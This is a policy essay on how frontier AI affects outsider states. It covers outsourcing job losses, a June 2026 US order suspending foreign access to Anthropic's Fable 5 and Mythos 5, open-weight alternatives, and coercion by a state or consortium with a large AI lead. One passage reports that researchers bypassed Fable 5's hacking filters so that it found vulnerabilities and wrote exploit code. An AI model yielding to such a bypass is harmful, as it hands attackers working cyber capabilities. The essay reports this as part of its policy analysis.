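The US has roughly 2.8 million customer service representatives. At Rogelberg's average wage, they earn about $96 billion a year, more than twice the revenue of the Philippine BPO industry. If a new model eliminated a tenth of the work in both countries, American workers would lose about $9.6 billion and the Philippines about $4 billion, so the US would bear about 70% of the combined loss. If companies cancelled foreign contracts first, and the model eliminated a tenth of the Philippine work but only a fiftieth of the American work, the US share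 would be about a third. Including India and other suppliers would lower both percentages, but the members' share would still be far above zero.

In the equal case, the loss would be roughly 25 times heavier for the Philippines than for the US, relative to the size of their economies. The Philippine loss of $4 billion is about 0.8% of the country's economy, while the American loss of $9.6 billion is about 0.03%. American employers would also keep the wages they no longer paid, so most of what American workers lost would remain in the US as profit. The US government could tax that profit to pay for retraining or benefits, though it might not choose to, while the Philippine government would not have that option.

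This also limits the protection Filipinos can expect from young Americans being in the same position. Unemployed graduates in Ohio can vote, and a US government under pressure from them might slow the release of a model, which would help workers in Manila too. But it could just as easily subsidise companies that keep their American staff, or penalise those that use foreign call centres. Either policy would make the Philippine contracts the cheapest to cut.

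## The June 2026 US order that cut foreign users off from two AI models

The Philippines may lose work because its foreign clients can use capable AI models, but a country can also lose out when its own people don't have access to them. This happened briefly in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans.

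### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models,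 such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, disagree about how dangerous this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

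On 26 June, the Commerce Department let "trusted partners" in the US use Mythos 5 again. An unnamed source told Reuters that there were more than 100 of them, including many of the largest US companies (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, South China Morning Post, 2026). The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
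|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | A small group of partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| From 1 July | The general public | Selected US organisations, with talks under way on 30 June about other partners, including foreign ones |

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

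### A licence requirement by letter

The Commerce Department normally changes its export rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, which takes months. An "is informed" letter lets the department tell one company, without these steps, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, effective immediately. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are confidential, and this one became public only because Bloomberg published the text four days later.

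The department cited two legal powers. One lets it impose interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, and notes that the department didn't specify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

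It is also doubtful whether using an AI model counts as an export. The user sends text and gets text back, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself advised that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

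The government's best counterargument may be that access to a model's answers amounts to access to the technology, because of distillation. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But under the export rules, handing over a finished computer program doesn't count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct much of that code from the program. It is hard to see why distillation should be different.

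None of this helped foreign users much. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, and the order ended a week later. A letter that takes effect within hours can do most of its harm before a court rules on it.

### What Australia lost

ACS, the professional association for Australia's computing industry, reported that the order had cut off Australia's access to Mythos. The country's security agencies and the organisations that defend its critical infrastructure had received the model only two weeks earlier.

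This probably overstates the loss. The agencies had received Mythos Preview, an earlier version, while the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that access to all its other models would continue, so the agencies may have kept Mythos Preview. They did lose Fable 5, as did every Australian business, and for a time they had no prospect of moving to Mythos 5.

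The order probably did more damage to Australia's confidence in future access. Australia is in the Five Eyes and would be a founding member of the consortium in the Forethought design, but the order made no exception for it or any other ally. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, yet British users also lost the model. The Commerce Department distinguished only between Americans and foreigners, so the order cut off users from eight of MacAskill's nine proposed founders, all but the US.

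### How dependence becomes leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for when a state uses its central position in an economic network to put pressure on others. According to the summary in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Farrell and Newman's 2019 article distinguishes two ways of doing this. The state can cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or watch what they send through it (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman's examples were the internet and the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

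Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, argue that frontier AI now fits the same pattern, with a handful of products and cloud services as the hub. They cite an estimate that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Their paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge generalising from one episode. But the basic conditions for leverage are clearly present, because supply is concentrated and the US government can order an American supplier to stop. Customers who used Fable 5 through other companies' cloud platforms lost it too, because the order bound Anthropic itself.

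How much leverage this gives depends on how quickly users can switch to an alternative. Suppose companies in a non-member state get $100 million of value a month from an American model and pay $20 million for it, half of which is profit for the supplier. If they lose access and have no alternative, they are $80 million a month worse off and the supplier loses $10 million, so members bear 11% of the $90 million total harm.

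If a rival model gives the companies $70 million of value a month for $10 million, they are only $20 million a month worse off. The supplier still loses $10 million, so the members' share of the loss is a third, leaving aside what the rival earns. A substitute therefore protects outsiders by reducing their loss and raising the members' share of the total. But if switching takes three months, the companies lose $240 million before they get any of this protection, and the supplier's government has most of its leverage during those months.

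Woodward and Rogoyski point out that US labs increasingly depend on foreign revenue, which gives them a reason not to cut off foreign users. That reason had little effect in June because the US government made the decision. Anthropic, which was losing the revenue, objected publicly but complied.

Building a rival model at home is too expensive for most states. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, about what a leading lab uses, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts.

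Matching this year's best AI model costs about ten times as much as matching last year's. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Better methods also halve the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so after a year a model can be reproduced for just over a third of the original cost. This comparison leaves out staff, failed experiments and know-how, which can't easily be bought, but it suggests why a few ambitious states might settle for a model that is a year old.

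Even then, they may still depend on the US. About 70% of the national AI projects that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates obtained American chips for a very large data centre project partly by accepting limits on its cooperation with China. The US secured those limits by offering access, without having to withdraw any.

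Some states outside the consortium could retaliate. The US would have to think carefully before cutting off Taiwan or the Netherlands, because the supply of advanced chips depends on them, but most states have nothing comparable to withhold.

Foreign users who lose access can look for other suppliers, but this takes time. The US deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe and China built their own satellite navigation systems and Russia revived its own, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did this despite being a US ally, because no promise of access would have been fully credible.

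Some suppliers tried to benefit from the June order immediately. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted one as free of "the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats all three announcements as responses to the ban. The order can explain the advertising and perhaps the timing, but not the models, which take longer than that to train. CEPA, a think tank, also says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. This is plausible, though figures on who switched would be better evidence than rival companies' advertisements.

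### Grading access by alliance

The June order treated all foreigners alike, unlike the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. That rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none, and all others faced a cap on how much computing power they could import. The rule also controlled, for the first time, the export of the weights of the most capable closed models.

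The eighteen allies included all eight of MacAskill's non-US founders, so a consortium might draw its line close to this one. States in the middle tier, some of them also US allies, objected strongly.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the Diffusion rule, before most of it had taken effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Bureau says it never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of what losses the tiers would have caused.

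Under the same November document, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau thinks the chips are too likely to reach unauthorised users there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, on different terms. In the first five countries, buyers with US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American company that meets them can therefore import chips for a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need.

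The rule also restricts data centres worldwide from supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other states. The department used to hold that providing computing power was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The November rule doesn't settle whether the June order was lawful, but the government clearly now wants to control remote use of AI hardware as well as shipments.

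This kind of discrimination is easy with physical goods. A chip has a delivery address, and its buyer has a registered headquarters and an owner. But a chatbot user may have given the company only an email address.

### Why Americans lost access too

The June order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost both models too. This changes the incentives in the earlier example. Suppose that US users are also $40 million a month worse off without the model, and that the supplier loses another $5 million of profit on their subscriptions. The government thinks that keeping foreigners off the model gives the US a security benefit worth $20 million a month.

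| $ million a month | Supplier can't check nationality | Supplier can check nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to foreign users | 80 | 80 |
| Loss to US users | 40 | 0 |
| Supplier's lost profit | 15 | 10 |
| Total harm | 135 | 90 |
| US share of the harm | 41% | 11% |

A government that cared only about its own country would not issue the order without nationality checks, because the US would lose 55 to gain 20. With checks, the US would lose only 10 for the same gain, so the government would issue it, even though the world as a whole would lose far more than it gained. Better identity checks would therefore reduce the harm from any one order but make issuing such orders more attractive.

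The actual government issued its order even though Anthropic couldn't check. It may have thought the security benefit was much larger, or it may not have realised that the company would have to switch the models off for everyone.

The US government's later decisions fit the simple rule better. American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. The second letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, after Rozenshtein had warned that excluding them might keep out researchers needed to fix the problem. Both exemptions reduced the harm to the US and left foreign organisations without access. They also show that it is easy to separate insiders from outsiders when the insiders are about a hundred named organisations rather than the general public.

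More companies may soon be able to tell which of their users are foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to identify these users and check whether any internal tool passes their requests to a restricted model. Many companies may have ignored this advice, but those that follow it to protect themselves from the next order also make that order easier for the US to impose.

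The government might not need such checks. The June order was hard to obey mainly because it covered foreigners inside the US. If it had covered only people outside the country, Anthropic could probably have blocked them by location, as online companies routinely do. Some people would have got around the block by disguising their location, and Americans abroad would have lost access, but most Americans would not have noticed.

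### A security measure that lasted 18 days

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive. The US made no known demand of any foreign government, and all the reported conditions for lifting the order were for Anthropic to meet. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but this remark is too vague to show an intention to coerce anyone.

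The government and Anthropic had also been feuding for months over the military use of AI, and some people suspected the order was partly meant to punish the company. If so, foreign users lost access partly because of a dispute they had no part in, which gives little reason to think anyone weighed their interests.

A company or government can export harm without hostility towards the people harmed, as when a company replaces a call centre in Manila with AI. The motive for the order matters mostly for predicting future cutoffs, since a government that acts only on security grounds will presumably impose them less often than one that also wants concessions.

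The security risk matters more directly, because reducing it would also benefit foreigners. Criminals who used Fable 5 to break into computers would have attacked targets in many countries. If the danger was as serious as the government claimed, other countries got some protection in exchange for their lost access. The administration told Fox Business that the method found by Amazon and five other companies gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. If Anthropic is right, the benefit was close to zero for everyone. The models that found the same vulnerabilities included Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the order did not cover. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

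The order lasted only 18 days and probably did little damage, partly because Fable 5 had been on sale for just three days and few users could have come to depend on it. Users could also go back to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 made some task 10% more productive than Opus 4.8 did, losing it for 18 days reduced a year's output on that task by about 0.5%. Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses whose work stopped halfway through, but most of them could presumably have resumed it with another model.

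This makes the June order a poor guide to what a serious cut-off would do. A better test would be the withdrawal of a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years, along with every older model from the same company. Foreign governments also had no evident part in restoring access, which came from a deal between Anthropic and Washington that Lutnick can reverse. OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the US government's request. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once someone has shown that it works, which seems a safer assumption than treating the June order as a one-off.

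### Open-weight models as a substitute

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Once a state has downloaded the weights, no foreign government can switch the model off. Its usefulness as a replacement depends on how much worse it is than the model the state has lost.

The most detailed comparison is of hacking ability, where the gap is easy to measure. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, in July 2026, and the British and American government AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of it that month. Woodward and Rogoyski report the main results:

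| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 (strongest models) |
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model took full control of a vulnerable program | 0 | 20 on average (most capable models) |

The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less out of those models than the table suggests.

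This lag is hard to express in months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, and K3 got slightly more than halfway through a similar one in July. If the two tests were about equally hard, K3 was about four to six months behind the best closed models on this kind of task. It was further behind on the 41 harder tasks, where it never fully succeeded. The lag for general office work could be quite different, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe K3 as a capable general-purpose system.

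A lag of half a year is tolerable for many purposes. A security team can sort through alerts, review code and decide which flaws to patch first without the best model. The lag is less tolerable when the attacker has the best model, and it is worst for a state that has lost access while its enemy still has it.

Running an open-weight model also takes hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough domestic capacity for sensitive government work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many middle-income states could afford. But they would probably have to buy American chips, and some now need an American licence to do so.

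China could restrict the supply of weights too. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft covers the weights of models that were trained on sensitive Chinese data and either have at least two trillion parameters, as K3 does, or rank among the world's top ten. But it would exempt open-source technology that is already public and grant automatic licences for some open-source exports.

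Companies already have to register before exporting the listed technologies (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a Chinese state media account as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the best-known Chinese developers, had completed registration for their open models by 22 October. That suggests China doesn't currently intend to block exports of such models. Still, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) expects Indian companies that build on these models to be less certain of getting future models.

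The US order in June cut off people who used a model over the internet, whereas the Chinese draft would control the transfer of the model itself and leave online use unrestricted. A state that wants protection from both governments should therefore download and keep its own copy of the weights, along with enough chips to run the model.

A stored copy doesn't improve, though. Open-weight models are only a few months behind on some tasks because Chinese companies keep publishing new ones. If a consortium stopped all rival frontier projects, the best model available to outsiders would be the last one anyone had published before the ban. A lag of five months would become seventeen months a year later, and it would keep growing as long as the consortium made progress and kept its weights secret.

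## Coercion by states with a large lead in AI

A consortium whose models kept improving while everyone else's stood still could coerce other states by force or threat, as well as refuse them access. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Whether AI could give anyone such a lead is disputed, but coercing a single weak state takes a far smaller one.

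### How an AI project might come to rule

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. They assume developers can make AI systems reliably follow instructions, so whoever governs the project decides what its systems do, including how they build their successors. If the systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply (an intelligence explosion), AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project could then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.

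How far this coercion could go depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how much it relies on anyone outside the project. MacAskill and Hadshar think some intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but they claim only that a very fast, sustained and concentrated one can't be ruled out. That possibility is a good reason to plan for one, even though they don't claim it will happen.

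Outside states would find a consortium harder to stop than a single country. They could pressure a single country to share its model weights by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply chain. A consortium would have more military power, might contain the whole supply chain, and would leave fewer states outside to object. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a consortium, largely because several governments are less likely than one to turn the project into a dictatorship.

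### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a route to dominance that needs no aggression. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. AGI might break this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output still. In the essay's simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches, after *t* years,

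*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* is a constant that sets the pace. Its growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose world output is 100, the leader has 60 of it, and everyone else has 40 and trades as a single bloc. If *k* = 0.001, the leader starts out growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
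|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Shortly afterwards the formula makes the leader's output infinite, so it can only describe a limited period before something else slows growth down.

The route works only if growth accelerates until output doubles at least every couple of years. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

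The leader must also start with more than half of world output. Otherwise the others can trade among themselves and outgrow the leader. Forethought notes that the US and its allies together already exceed half, but MacAskill's nine founders have only about 43% at market exchange rates. Adding the rest of the EU would bring them to around 55%. An early lead in AI could also raise the American share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. (Eight times today's 25% would be twice the world's output, so the estimate presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3.)

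Finally, the leader must stop others from copying its technology. Forethought considers this the most doubtful premise. Copying is easier than inventing, and AI is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and materials, most of which are outside the US. American AI companies competing for German customers would help German factories build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but that would make its own companies poorer.

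On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to become rare once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless the others attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. This may be right about research secrets, but foreign buyers could still take robots apart to learn how they work. A consortium would have an advantage over today's US in preventing this, since it would have one project instead of several competing sellers.

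A state could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's resources would keep that share after others had caught up technologically.

The danger for countries that fall behind is that they will have to rely on the goodwill of a state with fifty times their resources. Slower growth does not by itself harm them. In the table, their output still nearly triples in 16.5 years.

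### Intelligence, cyber operations and cheaper force

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys the military version of the argument, which it calls the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect that AI systems doing AI research will widen any lead until the leader can easily neutralise its opponents. The survey mostly collects predictions, so it is better evidence of what people believe than of what is possible.

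One prediction is that the leading state would know far more than its targets. It could analyse every message it intercepted, work out what a government would concede and design propaganda to divide that government's supporters. This advantage depends on whether the relevant facts can be intercepted and whether knowing them gives the leading state something to threaten or offer.

A state with a large lead in AI could use cyber operations to coerce other states. The most ambitious claim is that these operations could disable a country's ability to strike back. A related claim is that AI could make battlefield information untrustworthy. Either would require the targeted systems to have exploitable flaws that defenders don't find and fix first. The attack must also work when it is launched, although the attacker usually can't test it on those systems in advance.

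Military force could also become cheaper and more precise. Large swarms of coordinated drones could replace soldiers, and a leading state that risks machines instead of its own citizens has less to fear from voters. This assumes that the state can manufacture drones in huge numbers, which depends partly on the economic route, and that AI is reliable enough to trust with weapons. In negotiations with the US military that continued into early 2026, Anthropic maintained that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Better models may be reliable enough.

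### Nuclear deterrence

A state with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy an attacker's cities, so a rival would need a way to counter those weapons to gain a decisive advantage over it. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a proponent of the dominance doctrine, who suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The defence would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country launches 300 warheads and the defender has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. On average three get through, and the chance that none does is only about 5%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the defender needs a chance of more than 99.96% of stopping each one. In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent, since one unforeseen trick could defeat every interceptor at once. The leader could instead try to destroy the weapons before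 launch, but it would have to find nearly all of them.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the US might reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. The leading state would have to reduce the expected retaliation below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at the same time.

These doubts apply mainly to coercion of the seven nuclear-armed states outside the founding group: China, Russia, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Roughly 180 other non-founders have no nuclear weapons, and a coercer wouldn't need to defeat nuclear deterrence to threaten most of them. Some have an American guarantee, but it wouldn't help if the US were the one making threats.

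### Claude and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. On 13 February, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, whose data platforms the Pentagon uses widely. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, The Straits Times). Two days later, according to The Indian Express' *AI in warfare* (2026), none of the parties had publicly confirmed that Claude was used or revealed what it did.

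The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a military software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) doesn't name the operation. It notes that the government's records don't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the morality of the operation or something else. Before the sanctions, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to Claude's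 use in the operation.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., also left the operation unnamed, calling it a "sensitive overseas military operation", according to Martinez's *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (2026). Martinez and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) both report that the link to Venezuela comes from press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court. Anthropic had little reason to submit reports it knew to be wrong, but submitting them did not confirm that they were accurate. The "key role" in Martinez's title is stronger than the article supports, since Martinez acknowledges that nobody has disclosed what Claude did.

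The US military's general use of Claude is much better documented. An April court order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), dates its use "in connection with various military operations" to 2024. According to Martinez, the tasks listed in the court documents include processing classified documents, summarising threat assessments and translating intercepted material. Claude may have done any of these for the Venezuelan operation, but no public evidence shows which it did, how well it did them, or what the military would have done without it.

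We can't conclude that AI made the difference, because the US was already vastly stronger than Venezuela and had captured another Latin American leader, Panama's Manuel Noriega, in January 1990, after invading with over 20,000 troops. Claude also seems to have been replaceable. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that replacing Claude had no operational impact. He has an interest in reassuring his largest customers, and the replacement may be just as capable, but his remark suggests that restrictions imposed by a single AI company won't hold back a government that can buy elsewhere.

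Anthropic's restrictions probably wouldn't have protected Venezuela. Its usage policy forbids supporting violence, as press reports noted, but the military had separate terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. One of the two limits Anthropic insisted on keeping was a ban on the mass surveillance of Americans, which doesn't cover people in Venezuela.

### Why coercion is so easy to export

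When a state hands over an oilfield under threat, the coercer gains what the target loses, and nothing new is produced. This differs from a company replacing a call centre with AI, where the workers can find other jobs and the world as a whole may gain.

Let *T* be the value of the concession, *c* the members' losses from obtaining it (including from any retaliation), and *d* the further damage to the target. The members' gain *G* is *T*, and the total harm *H* is *T* + *c* + *d*. Members bear only *c*, so self-interested members go ahead whenever *T* > *c*. Because *H* is always larger than *G*, every act of coercion that benefits the members leaves the world worse off.

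| | Concession *T* | Members' cost *c* | Further damage *d* | Total harm *H* | Members' share *s* | Do members go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead in AI | 50 | 60 | 40 | 150 | 40% | No |
| Large lead, same demand | 50 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Large lead, larger demand | 200 | 10 | 20 | 230 | 4% | Yes |

In the second row, precise force does half as much incidental damage as in the first. But the target is much worse off because it loses 70, whereas in the first row the members would have left it alone. A larger lead also lets the members demand more, which raises both their gain and the target's loss. No other harm in this series of cases follows quite this pattern. A more capable model may destroy more jobs abroad, but it also destroys jobs at home, while a more capable army used against another state doesn't inflict the same harm on its own country.

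If the lead is large enough, a state can coerce another with a threat alone. Then *c* and *d* fall almost to zero, and so does the members' share. The target changes its policy, perhaps without anyone outside the two governments learning why, so a count of military operations would miss the most successful coercion.

The example assumes that the concession is worth the same to both sides and affects nobody else, but either assumption can be false. Forcing a state to shut down an AI project that endangers everyone could benefit the whole world, including the state's own citizens. Many people would say the same about removing some dictators. The calculation should include these benefits, although a coercing state will be tempted to exaggerate them.

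### What could hold a coercer back

Retaliation raises *c*. Suppose the larger demand in the table carries a 10% chance of a war that would cost the members 2,000. Their expected cost rises from 10 to 210, which is more than the concession is worth, so they hold back. A nuclear-armed state can credibly create such a risk, but Venezuela could not. Members can therefore impose this harm mostly on weak states.

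Strong states might also act before the lead becomes overwhelming. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that the prospect of a world government would make outsiders more likely to steal model weights, cut corners on safety in their own projects or attack the leader's facilities. Any of these could badly hurt the consortium's members. The researchers Patell and Guest cite disagree about how likely such attacks are, with views on preventive war ranging from quite likely to very unlikely.

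Weaker states could pool their resources instead. Countries outside the nine founders produce about 57% of world output, enough in principle to win the growth race described above. But they include China, India, Russia and most of the EU, which would make an awkward alliance. A consortium could also offer good terms to a few of these countries and leave the rest too small to resist.

Rivals may also catch up, which would limit how long a leader can coerce other states. A target that expects the lead to last two years may decide to hold out. But if it loses an oilfield or its government is replaced in that time, the change may outlast the lead. A temporary lead could also make coercion more likely, because the leader knows it must act before rivals catch up.

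Public opinion in the leading states could also limit coercion. Forethought points out that excluding other democracies from trade to achieve dominance would conflict with many Americans' values. That objection would be weaker if the targets were unpopular dictatorships.

### The leading member and the junior members

Members of the consortium might restrain one another. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate this with a deliberately simple model, in which the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, there is a 20% risk that the leader will try to make it autocratic. If four leaders would all have to agree, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

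The low figure assumes that each of the four has a veto. In MacAskill's design, the US can settle ordinary decisions alone with its 52% of the votes, so the relevant figure for those is still 20%. The other founders are better protected on major decisions because they can block them.

The model also assumes that each government's chance of turning authoritarian is independent of the others', although political movements often spread across borders. One commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's note observes that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so the members could turn authoritarian together. A 5% chance of a movement that turned all four governments authoritarian would make the risk about thirty times the model's 0.16%.

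Voting rights also protect the junior members only while the US respects the results of votes. The plan, as Forethought summarises it, lets the US "call the shots day to day", which presumably includes operating the most capable models. If the US lost a vote and ignored the result, the Netherlands or Japan could stop supplying chipmaking equipment. That would hurt the project if it needed more chips, but much less if its AI systems had already helped to build a domestic supply chain. After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, the junior members can't assume that the US would spare them.

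The growth argument should also worry junior members. Imagine a hundred people who each own a hundredth of the economy. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought raises this as an objection to its own argument, because people who foresee the second split might refuse to join the first bloc. It replies that a shared ideology might keep the bloc united, or that members might use AI to make binding promises not to split again.

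If the founders outgrew the rest of the world and the US then stopped trading with its partners, the model predicts that the US would outgrow them too. It would not need any allies to do this, because it already produces about 60% of the founders' combined output. A junior member that helps to build an overwhelming lead over the rest of the world is therefore relying on the US not to cut off trade with it later and outgrow it as well.

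### Promises of restraint

A state with a large lead in AI could try to reassure other states in advance that it would show restraint. Patell and Guest study how the US could do this, defining restraint as a decision not to threaten its adversaries' *survival* even if AI made that easy. They highlight two obstacles. Penalties that seem large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions also change, because governments change and power may corrupt the people who hold it.

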